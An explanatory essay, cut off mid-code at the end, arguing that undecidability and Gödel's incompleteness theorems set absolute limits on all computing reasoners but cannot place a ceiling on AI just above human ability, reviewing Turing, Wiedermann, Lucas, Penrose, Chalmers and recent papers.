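# Why limits shared by all computers cannot place a ceiling just above humans

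## What do undecidability and incompleteness rule out?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer, and its founding results are negative. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that, roughly, no consistent list of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic settles every arithmetical question. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that some precisely defined yes-or-no problems have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever.

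Some writers have since argued that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence because no computer can solve the halting problem or escape Gödel's theorems. Whether this follows depends on exactly what the theorems rule out, which is less than many people assume.

### Turing machines and universality

Proving that no mechanical procedure solves a problem requires an exact definition of "mechanical procedure". Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table gives a symbol to write or erase, a move of one square left or right, and the next state. Turing's first example has four states. The machine prints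 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints 1 and moves right, then moves right again and returns to its starting state, so it prints alternating 0s and 1s on every other square for as long as it runs.

Turing's main argument that such a simple device can carry out any mechanical procedure was an analysis of a person calculating on paper (in 1936 a "computer" was a clerk). Such a person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, takes in a bounded number of squares at a glance, shifts attention a bounded distance at a time, and passes through finitely many relevant states of mind. A machine's table of instructions can reproduce all of that. Turing also gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on states of mind. In it, the clerk does one step per sitting and leaves a written note on how to continue, so the note and the paper together determine the rest of the calculation.

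A machine's table is a finite text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing also showed how to turn any table into a whole number. He then designed one fixed machine that reads the description of any other machine and prints whatever that machine would print. A machine or programming language is universal if it can simulate every Turing machine in this way, given enough time and memory. Almost all programming languages are universal, and ordinary computers would be too if their memory were unlimited.

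### A thesis about procedures and a claim about physics

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and yields its result in finitely many steps. A person with pencil and paper could in principle follow it without insight or ingenuity. Because "effective" is an informal notion, the usual view is that the thesis has strong evidence but no proof, although the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a proof is possible. Much of the evidence is that Church, Turing and others started from very different definitions and arrived at the same class of functions.

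All of this concerns what a person can calculate by following rules. A stronger claim is that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine can. One version, named the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. It is not known whether this thesis is true.

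The theorems below apply to Turing machines, but they apply to a brain or a physical computer only if nothing in its workings goes beyond a Turing machine. Logic alone does not settle whether that is so. A machine that took one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps within two moments. It could solve the halting problem by running the program in question and checking afterwards whether the program had stopped. István Németi and colleagues have described a device that would get a similar result from gravitational time dilation, and they maintain that it does not conflict with accepted physics. Such hypothetical computation, which solves problems that no Turing machine can solve, is called hypercomputation, and nobody has built a hypercomputer.

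### The halting problem

Textbooks usually credit the halting problem to Turing, but his 1936 proof dealt with a neighbouring question, whether a machine will go on printing digits forever. The logician Martin Davis formulated the halting problem itself in the early 1950s. A very short proof comes from the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, who published it in a letter of 1965 that the blogger egdaylight reprints. Suppose that someone has written a tester T: given the text of any program, T always comes back with the correct answer, "halts" or "runs forever". Now write this program:

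```
P:  if T(P) = "halts", go back to the start of P
    otherwise, stop
```

P loops forever if T outputs "halts" and stops if T outputs "runs forever". T is wrong about P in both cases, so nobody can write such a tester. P can refer to itself because there are standard ways to give a program access to its own text.

The function T, which pairs each program with the right answer about whether it halts, is well defined because every program either halts or does not, but no program computes it. Strachey's conclusion that T cannot exist therefore goes too far, as egdaylight points out, following a reader who objected at the time.

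The proof also shows how to construct, for any proposed tester T, a program P on which T fails. A sound tester never gives a false answer, though it may run forever without answering. If T is sound, it cannot answer either "halts" or "runs forever" for P, because P would then do the opposite. So T never answers, and P, which is waiting for the answer, never stops. Anyone who knows that T is sound can follow this reasoning and correctly conclude that P runs forever. It is easy to write a second tester that gets P right, though that tester will fail on another program constructed the same way.

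Undecidability is a property of problems, not of single instances. A problem is an infinite family of questions, and an instance is one of those questions, such as whether a particular program halts. A problem is undecidable if no single program answers correctly on every instance. For any one instance, either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, though it can be extremely hard to know which.

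A table of stored answers can likewise answer any finite set of instances. A sound tester must therefore abstain on infinitely many programs, because a table could fill any finite number of gaps and make the tester perfect. Turing made this point in 1936 about the sequence that records which machines print digits forever. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, any given number of its figures could be calculated, "but not by a uniform process". After enough figures, an essentially new method would be needed to get more.

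### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's theorems concern proof. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves one or the other. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives, the results are these:

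- **First theorem.** If a system F is consistent, a program can list its axioms, and F contains a certain amount of arithmetic, then F is incomplete: there is a statement that F neither proves nor disproves.
- **Second theorem.** If F meets the same conditions, with slightly more arithmetic, then F does not prove the arithmetical statement that expresses F's own consistency.

The first incompleteness theorem needs each of its conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete. Taking all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms also gives a complete system, but no program could list those axioms. A system with too little arithmetic can also be complete, as are the theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and Alfred Tarski's version of elementary Euclidean geometry. Seven simple axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication provide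 enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

Gödel's own proof constructs a statement that is true exactly when F does not prove it. A shorter proof uses the halting problem. It works because whole numbers can encode the steps of a computation, which lets arithmetic express facts about programs. The course notes *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* describe how to write, for any machine and input, a formula that some whole number satisfies exactly when the machine accepts that input.

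The rest of the proof takes a few lines, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses it to teach the theorem in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. Suppose that F were complete and proved only truths. Given a program M, we could go through all possible proofs in F, one after another, until we found a proof that M halts or a proof that M runs forever. We would always find one because F is complete, and its conclusion would be true because F proves only truths. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so no such F exists.

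The argument assumes soundness, but the first theorem requires only consistency, which is a weaker condition because a system can prove falsehoods without contradicting itself. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough, and Aaronson gives a version of that result in terms of programs. It uses an easier task than the halting problem. Given a program M that may accept, reject or run forever, the task is to answer "accepts" if M accepts, "rejects" if M rejects, and either one if M runs forever. If a program could do this, one could use it to build a program Q that reads the text of any M and does the opposite of what M does when run on its own text. Q would always accept or reject, but when run on its own text it would have to accept if it rejects and reject if it accepts, so no program can do the task. F therefore can't be both complete and consistent, because one could then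 do the task by searching F for a proof that M accepts or a proof that it doesn't. If M stops, F can verify the run step by step, so a proof of the wrong answer would make F contradict itself.

The derivation also shows that every truth about halting that a sound system cannot prove has the form "program M never halts". When a program does halt, even a weak system can prove it by working through the run.

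In these theorems, "unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular system. If a system cannot prove a statement, one can add the statement as an axiom and get a new system that proves it, though there will be other statements the new system cannot prove. Mathematicians can also go beyond a system in less trivial ways. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, cannot prove this. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, but Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a stronger form of induction. Some philosophers hold that human minds escape every such system, but these examples don't settle whether they do.

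### Degrees of undecidability

Some undecidable problems are harder than others, and the arithmetical hierarchy sorts them by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" needed to state them. A program can check whether a machine M has stopped by a given step *t*. The halting problem asks whether there is a *t* by which M has stopped, and it belongs to the class Σ1 (sigma one). Running M will eventually confirm a yes answer, but no general method confirms every no. The opposite pattern, "for all *t*, M has not stopped by step *t*", belongs to Π1 (pi one), where running M is sure to confirm only the no answers. Σ2 problems have a "there is" followed by a "for all". Turing's original question is an example, because a machine eventually dries up if there is a step *s* such that, for all later steps *t*, it prints no digit at *t*. Watching the machine confirms neither answer, since it may start printing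 again after a long gap or stop after printing many digits. Even a device that answered every halting question correctly could not decide all Σ2 problems. It could confirm their yes answers, in this case by trying one *s* after another until it found one after which a search for another digit would never halt. The classes continue with Σ3, Σ4 and so on without end, and each contains problems that are not in the one below.

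### Absolute limits and relative ceilings

Here, a reasoner is anything that takes in questions and either answers or abstains, such as a person, a research group or a program. An absolute limit holds for every reasoner of a given kind, however capable. For example, the undecidability of the halting problem is an absolute limit on reasoners that work by computation. A relative ceiling stops one reasoner from exceeding another by more than a stated margin. An example is the claim, now known to be false, that no chess program would ever beat the world champion in a match.

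The undecidability that limits every tester does not restrict how much better one tester can be than another. For example, one tester might abstain on every program, while another has a table of correct answers for all programs up to a million characters long. (The table would not fit in the observable universe, but that is a physical limit, not a consequence of undecidability.) Both testers abstain on infinitely many programs, as any sound tester must under the theorem, but the one with the table settles an astronomical number of questions that the other leaves unanswered.

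The ceiling claim is that AI cannot go far beyond the best human performance, so the ceiling it proposes is relative to humans. If the claim is true, there will be no superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The theorems of Gödel and Turing establish absolute limits. The question is whether those limits can support a relative ceiling near the human level, either alone or with a further premise about brains, physics or the difficulty of problems.

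## How is uncomputability used to argue that AI cannot go far beyond humans?

The theorems of Gödel and Turing are not about humans, so deriving a ceiling near the human level from them requires an added premise about where humans stand. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann tried to supply one in *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* (2012). He placed human intelligence at a level of the arithmetical hierarchy and argued that we should not expect machines to rise much above that level.

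### Wiedermann's argument

Wiedermann assumes that thinking is a form of computation in both people and machines. A cognitive system of fixed size has a finite, though possibly enormous, number of possible configurations. (The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can store about 10³¹ bits.) Such a system therefore behaves like a finite-state transducer, a device with finitely many internal states that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs.

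Cognitive systems also evolve. Wiedermann represents this as an infinite sequence of transducers, each of which replaces the one before and keeps some of its states, so information passes down the generations. There may be no program that generates the sequence, because natural selection or unpredictable events can determine the next transducer. Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen had shown earlier that these sequences have the same power as interactive Turing machines with advice. An interactive Turing machine receives new input while it runs and keeps its memory from one task to the next. Advice is a finite string from outside the machine that may depend on how many symbols the machine has read, but not on which ones.

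The right advice would let such a machine solve the halting problem. For each *n*, the advice could be the longest running time of any program of size *n* that eventually halts on an input of size *n*. The machine could then run any program of that size on such an input for that many steps, and if the program was still running, it would never stop. No program can calculate these running times for every *n*, but each is just a number, so the advice exists even though nobody knows how to get it. This is what Wiedermann means when he says that cognitive systems have "super-Turing" power.

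Machines with advice form infinite hierarchies, in which each level has more advice and can solve problems that no lower level can. According to Wiedermann, some of the levels correspond roughly to human intelligence and infinitely many lie above it. So far the argument points away from a ceiling, and he says himself that in theory the power of cognitive systems has no upper limit.

Wiedermann then proposes that the class Σ2, which contains the problems of the form "there is an *x* such that for all *y*", is an upper bound on human-level intelligence. He relies partly on the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who suggested that human minds might be able to decide statements of this form, and partly on the red–green Turing machine, a model that Wiedermann devised with van Leeuwen. This machine never stops, and each of its states is either red or green. It accepts an input if there is a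 step after which it stays green forever, a condition that has the Σ2 form. Wiedermann compares the changes of colour to a person wavering between accepting and rejecting an answer to a hard question.

The last step uses the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the maximum number of steps that a Turing machine with *k* states can run before halting if it starts on a blank tape. A five-state machine can run for 47,176,870 steps. As *k* increases, the maximum grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power could not keep up. Wiedermann concludes that AI may well reach the human level, but that we cannot expect substantial progress towards higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

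The thesis about Σ2 cannot support a ceiling near the human level, even if it is true, because it sets a maximum for human ability but no minimum. A pocket calculator is within the same maximum, and so is every computer program, because every problem that a program can decide belongs to Σ2. An AI could solve far more problems than any human without leaving the class. Wiedermann would need to show that humans are close to the top of Σ2, and he expressly does not claim that human-level systems can solve all the problems in it. He observes only that people sometimes solve particular cases, which is weak evidence because for any single case, some trivial program prints the right answer.

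The Busy Beaver step has a similar weakness. Any reasoner that works by computation and never gives a false answer can settle only finitely many Busy Beaver numbers, but it doesn't follow that humans and AI systems will get stuck at about the same one.

Wiedermann (2015), in *Answering Curious Questions about Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the Σ2 thesis and adds that nobody can harness the super-Turing power for practical purposes. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) apply the same model to AI in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*. They argue that a language model with fixed weights is equivalent to a finite-state transducer, and that an endless series of ever larger language models is equivalent to an interactive Turing machine with advice. They use "super-Turing" to mean only that no interactive machine without advice can simulate such a series, not that the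 series can solve undecidable problems. In this framework, a single brain and a single language model are the same kind of device, and so are a line of evolving brains and a line of evolving models. The framework therefore doesn't place the machines' limit close to ours.

### Which superintelligence does the argument rule out?

The abstract of the 2012 paper uses "superintelligence" for any intelligence above human level, but the conclusion uses it for the ability to solve problems that the human mind cannot solve even in principle. Wiedermann says machines will not have this second ability. He accepts that future systems will solve the problems that humans can solve in principle, and will do so "substantially faster and more reliably than humans".

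A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program by hand, so humans can in principle solve every problem that a computer can. By this standard, a machine would not count as superintelligent even if it took one afternoon to find a proof that would take all the world's mathematicians a million years. Only a hypercomputer could qualify, and Wiedermann mentions computing with black holes as perhaps the one theoretically promising way to exceed the limits of ordinary computers.

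The usual definition of superintelligence is much less demanding. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". One form he describes is speed superintelligence, a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Wiedermann comes close to predicting such a system. Under Bostrom's definition, the argument shows only that a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem. That limit applies to any system that works by computation, and it doesn't rule out one that outdoes us at physics, medicine, programming and everything else people work on.

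Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, also connect superintelligence with hypercomputation. They argue against the hope that quantum computers will produce superintelligence by solving problems that no Turing machine can solve. They are right that there is no good evidence quantum computers can do this, and a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though often very slowly. But superintelligence as Bostrom defines it doesn't require hypercomputation, and Grabowska and Gunia remark that researchers who discuss superintelligence usually leave hypercomputation out. They also find too little evidence that quantum computers could help by speeding up existing algorithms, but they don't rule out that superintelligence could arrive by another route.

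### The missing premise

Without the details of Wiedermann's model, the inference from uncomputability to a ceiling goes like this:

1. Every AI system is a reasoner that works by computation.
2. Every reasoner that works by computation fails on infinitely many instances of the halting problem.
3. Therefore, every AI system fails on infinitely many instances of the halting problem.
4. Therefore, no AI system can go far beyond the best humans.

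Line 3 follows from the first two lines, but line 4 does not follow from line 3. "Every reasoner fails on some problem" describes each reasoner separately, so it does not support a comparison between them such as "no reasoner does much better than humans". Similarly, nobody can run 100 metres in zero time, but some people run it twice as fast as others.

The argument would be valid with an added premise that the best humans already solve nearly everything a reasoner working by computation could solve. But that premise and line 1 would then establish the conclusion by themselves, without the halting problem. The whole difficulty would be showing that humans are so near the limit, which the theorems do not show.

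The argument could also add the premise that humans are exempt from the limit. If they were, people could solve some instances that a given AI could not, but the AI could still be far ahead of them on all the other instances.

A tester with a table of stored answers settles only finitely many more programs than one that always abstains, but one tester can also settle infinitely many more than another. A weak tester might run each program for a thousand steps, answer "halts" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise abstain. A stronger one could run the program for as long as necessary while searching through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic, which mathematicians take to prove only truths, for a proof that the program never halts. It would correctly identify every program that halts, including those that take a trillion years, and infinitely many that run forever, such as all those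 that just keep counting upwards from some starting number. The weak tester would never identify a program that runs forever. Yet both would fail on infinitely many programs, as Turing's result requires.

Real systems differ in the same way. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 programs from an annual competition for software verification tools. The models had to say whether each program terminates on all inputs, or answer "unknown". The scoring penalizes overconfidence. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, and a correct "does not terminate" earns 1 if the model also supplies a valid description of an infinite run. An "unknown" scores 0, while a wrong "does not terminate" loses 16 points and a wrong "terminates" loses 32.

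With a single answer per program, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored −5,145. The researchers also tried a more cautious method, sampling ten answers and counting any disagreement as "unknown". GPT-4o then scored 546 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 3,520, which would have put GPT-5 behind only the winning specialised tool. The same undecidability theorem applies to both models, so it did not prevent a very large improvement within about a year. However, GPT-5 gave a valid description of the infinite run for only about 41% of the non-terminating programs that it identified correctly, and the test did not compare the models with humans.

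### Humans in recent papers on Gödelian limits

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply results like Gödel's and Turing's to current AI. Some describe the resulting limits as ceilings, so their assumptions about people matter.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write that making language models larger has "innate theoretical ceilings". In one of their proofs, they list all the models and all the possible questions, and define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model at the same place in the list says. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The same construction works for people. One could list them, put one question to each, and define the correct answer as something that the person didn't say. Mohsin and colleagues also prove that any program that answers every halting question is wrong infinitely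 often, which applies equally to a person who answers by computation. Their computability results are therefore absolute limits, and don't determine how far AI can exceed humans.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines incompleteness with chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some physical systems. If an initial error ε grows at a rate λ, a prediction stays within a tolerance δ only up to a time of about (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε), called the prediction horizon, where *C* is a constant. Ganguly argues that no algorithmic agent can work out its own prediction horizon in every environment, however much computing power it has. The paper never compares such agents with humans. Under its formula, an agent with a smaller initial error can predict further ahead, but each thousandfold reduction in that error adds only a fixed amount of time.

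*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes trade-offs between desirable properties of language models. It compares these trade-offs to Gödel's incompleteness theorems only as a historical analogy and does not derive them from the theorems.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) means the ability to solve any problem, no algorithm can have it, because some problems are undecidable. Majumdar adds that humans aren't general in any formal sense either. They do well on tasks that their environment and culture prepared them for, but fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines. Majumdar proposes to define generality relative to a specified mix of tasks and limits on time, memory and computation. Under this definition, one can compare an AI with a person by their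 average performance on the same tasks, and the existence of undecidable problems does not keep the two averages close.

Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify, in every case, whether a system is generally intelligent. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) prove that no program can certify every AI as safe. All three proofs limit what the checker can do and set no ceiling on the AI's abilities.

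One recent theorem does seem to favour humans. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in their title. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and a human-level reasoner if it can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

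The proof uses a variant of Strachey's program, built so that any answer an AI system A gives about it is wrong. If A is accurate, it cannot solve this instance, but people who trust A can, just as anyone who knows that a tester is sound can work out what Strachey's program will do. Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version with a time limit. For any number of steps *T*, they construct a program with a short proof that it does not halt within *T* steps, but A cannot establish this without running for almost *T* steps.

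Panigrahy and Sharan define human-level reasoning so strictly that a single failure disqualifies a system. An AI could surpass every mathematician on all other problems and still fall short of "human level" in this sense. People have an advantage on the special program because they assume that A is accurate, and a second AI that made the same assumption could reach the same conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances".

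*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft from September 2026, explicitly answers the objection that humans have the same limits. It argues that no consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system of rules can derive a certain statement about its own limits. To apply this to language models, Buono treats a model as a huge but finite set of rules, one for each text that fits into its context window. Each rule extends its text by the model's most probable next token. Buono concedes that a language model may not be expressive enough for the theorem to apply, and so also considers one combined with a proof checker.

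In an appendix, Buono addresses the objection "Humans Are Also Finite, So They Have the Same Limit" and largely accepts it. If human mathematical reasoning is a finite system of this kind, the theorem covers it too, and Buono says the aim was never to show that language models are specially limited compared with people. The argument therefore sets an absolute limit on language models but does not place a ceiling just above humans.

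The main text is hard to reconcile with that answer. There, Buono claims that an AI cannot discover its own fundamental limits by itself, although it can understand them once told, and that any limit it states must have come from human developers or observers. Similarly, a jurist may find a flaw in a legal system that mechanically applying its rules could never reveal. In both cases a human outside the system sees what it misses, but the appendix gives no reason why another program could not do the same. The claim about AI is also too strong, because a system of rules can derive a statement of its own limits, on the condition that it is consistent. In the standard proof of Gödel's second theorem, the formal system itself proves that if it is consistent, then it cannot prove its Gödel sentence.

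Other authors openly exempt humans from the limits on computers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Such an argument can succeed only if brains do something that no computer can reproduce.

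## Are human brains exempt from these limits?

If human brains work by computation, people have the same absolute limits as machines, so those limits cannot place a ceiling just above us. But the philosopher J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds are not machines, and others have supposed that people are hypercomputers. If any of them are right, the limits apply to computers but not to people.

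### Turing's answer

The idea predates Lucas's version. Turing (1950) discussed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* under the heading "The Mathematical Objection". The objection is that for any given machine, one can construct a question that defeats it, as Strachey's program defeats any tester, but that the human intellect has no such weakness.

Turing's short reply was that people had stated "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also doubted that showing a machine to be wrong means much. Anyone who puts the critical question to a machine and gets a definite answer knows that the answer is wrong, and may feel superior. But people often give wrong answers too, and the person has beaten only that one machine, not all machines at once. Turing wrote that some person might be cleverer than any given machine, but then other machines might be cleverer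 again.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, tried to prove that human minds are exempt. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. Writing the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference gives a formal system in which everything the machine can produce as true corresponds to a theorem. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, a statement that is true exactly when the system does not prove it. The machine therefore can't produce the sentence as true. Lucas argued that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true, so the machine is not a complete model of that person's mind.

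An engineer could add the sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would make a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine that is supposed to do everything a mind can do, and Lucas then points to something it cannot do. The opponent may change the machine as often as he likes, and Lucas may answer each time. He therefore replies to Turing that he doesn't need to beat all machines at once, because anyone who believes the mind is a machine must believe it is some particular machine, and one failure is enough to rule that machine out.

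Lucas says the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, so he is not arguing for a ceiling. He calls the question the machine cannot answer "rather niggling", and accepts that machines could outdo people in nearly all other respects. A machine could therefore be far ahead of every living mathematician and still be unable to assert its own Gödel sentence.

### What a person adds to the proof

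The main objection to Lucas is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if a system F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence, G(F), is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that if some sound formal system F captured all of human reasoning, F could prove this conditional too, though not its own consistency. F can therefore reproduce Gödel's argument as well as a person can. It lacks only the premise that F is consistent, and anyone who asserts G(F) outright needs grounds for that premise.

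There are very good grounds for believing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But such grounds can mislead, as Lucas acknowledges with the example of naive set theory, which seemed to be part of common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. Someone who had used Lucas's method on naive set theory before anyone noticed the contradiction would have judged a false statement to be true.

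A formal system that captured a human mind could be as complicated as a brain. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might never understand such a system well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Benacerraf thought Lucas could establish at most that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetical ability, or people cannot comprehend any system that does. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the sentence. Even if they did, he would also have to know that the system is consistent.

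Hilary Putnam and Hartley Rogers had raised the problem of consistency before Lucas published, and his paper gives several replies. He says that people contradict themselves but treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He adds that a mind can argue informally for its own consistency from outside any formal system, and that people have to assume they are consistent if they are to think at all.

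These replies may show that people can reasonably assume their own consistency. They don't show that the assumption is true, or that a machine couldn't make a similar one about some system on similar evidence. Lucas answers that a machine that takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine, with a new part, while a conscious being can reflect on itself without one. Gödel's theorem doesn't support this claim about consciousness. Lucas more or less concedes this when he writes that his thesis has become "more a matter of conceptual analysis" than of mathematical discovery.

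Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought the argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, applies the same trick to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. So if he is consistent, he can't assert it, which makes it true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, and so can a computer. The parallel with Gödel is not exact, since Whiteley's sentence is about a person's assertions and Gödel's is about numbers, and some philosophers have defended Lucas on this point. But the example does show that people, like machines, can be unable to assert a truth about themselves, and no one would conclude from it that Lucas was less intelligent than his colleagues.

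### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the debate in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) with a version that uses Turing's theorem and has many of the same problems as Lucas's. He was more careful in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first argued that no "knowably sound" formal system captures human mathematical reasoning. Chalmers accepts this, but points out that it leaves open the obvious possibility that human reasoning is a sound system whose soundness people cannot establish.

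Penrose tried to rule this out too. He argued that if a formal system were ours, we could check that each of its axioms is true and each of its rules is valid, because mathematicians don't rely on rules they find dubious. Chalmers replies that the system might be a simulation of an entire brain. There is a standard way to turn such a program into axioms and rules, but the resulting "rules" might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

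Chalmers finds Penrose's second argument more interesting. Suppose that a mathematician, Anna, knows that the formal system F captures her reasoning. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Anna knows that she is sound, so she knows that F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the added statement "Anna's reasoning is F". The added statement is true, so F′ is sound as well, and Anna knows this.
3. Anna therefore knows that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
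4. But Anna's reasoning, together with her knowledge that it is F, amounts to F′, and F′ cannot prove G(F′).

This is a contradiction, so Penrose concludes that no formal system captures Anna's reasoning. As Chalmers points out, the contradiction would show only that she can't *know* which system does. That would still be surprising, because it would mean that even brain science could never tell her.

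Chalmers traces the contradiction to the first step, where Anna knows that she is sound. He shows that this kind of self-knowledge leads to a contradiction even without any reference to formal systems or computers. Take any reasoner that can do basic arithmetic and draw simple inferences. Suppose that whenever it can assert something, it can also assert that it believes it. Suppose also that it knows these facts about itself. Gödel's method then gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "this reasoner does not believe G".

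G states that the reasoner does not believe G. If the reasoner believed G, it would therefore believe that it does not believe G. But it would also be aware of believing G, so its beliefs would contradict each other. The reasoner can work this out. If it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. That is what G states, so it comes to believe G and becomes inconsistent.

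A consistent reasoner of this kind therefore cannot be certain of its own consistency. The derivation never assumes that the reasoner works by computation, so it would apply to a hypercomputer too. If Chalmers is right, no consistent reasoner of this kind, whatever it is made of, could have the ability that Lucas and Penrose attribute to people.

Penrose replies that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions need to be sound. But it is hard to know which conclusions those are. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe published it in 1879, and Percy Heawood did not show that it was wrong until 1890.

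Penrose also looked for a physical process that could make the brain uncomputable. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a Turing machine can simulate them. He suggested that a future theory of quantum gravity would describe uncomputable processes, and that the brain uses these processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is probably too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to influence the firing of neurons, which Penrose agrees is a classical process. The proposal could still be right, but Penrose made it mainly because of his argument from Gödel, and without that argument there is little evidence for it.

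### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human proof could ever settle them. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, stresses that Gödel's conclusion concerns what an idealised mind could prove in principle. Such a mind is free of the defects and limitations of actual people and never proves anything false.

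If no Turing machine can list exactly the statements that such a mind could ever prove, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can, those statements are the theorems of a formal system F, which is consistent because they are all true. G(F) is then true but F doesn't prove it, so the mind can't prove it either. The mind also can't prove the negation of G(F), because the negation is false. G(F) is therefore a problem that no human could ever solve.

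Koellner gives a formal framework in which Gödel's disjunction is a theorem. Results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that no argument within this framework can establish the first alternative, that the mind surpasses every machine. The framework's axioms appear to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. Penrose's 1994 argument also needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner constructs a natural system with such notions and proves the disjunction there too.

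Gödel was convinced that the first alternative was true, though he did not think he could prove it. But he did not believe that the brain was exempt, and said that it "to all appearances is a finite machine with a finite number of parts". He took the first alternative to imply that the mind's workings are not reducible to the brain's. Anyone who cites Gödel in support of an exemption therefore has to accept that the mind is more than the brain.

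Neither alternative would put a ceiling near the ability of actual mathematicians, who fall far short of the idealised mathematician. A machine could prove more in a day than all of them will prove in their lifetimes, without proving anything that the idealised mathematician could not.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, which gives humans an advantage, looks like a rigorous version of Lucas's argument. Its definitions of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning also cover systems that use randomness. An accurate system must have no chance of giving a wrong answer, while a human-level reasoner needs only some chance of solving each instance that a human can provably solve. Trust is the assumption that the system is accurate, which may rest on proof or testing and may be mistaken.

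One of the tasks in their proof is deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", which means that it stops on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The example is this program, which can refer to its own text:

```
1  procedure Gödel_program
2      if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved" then
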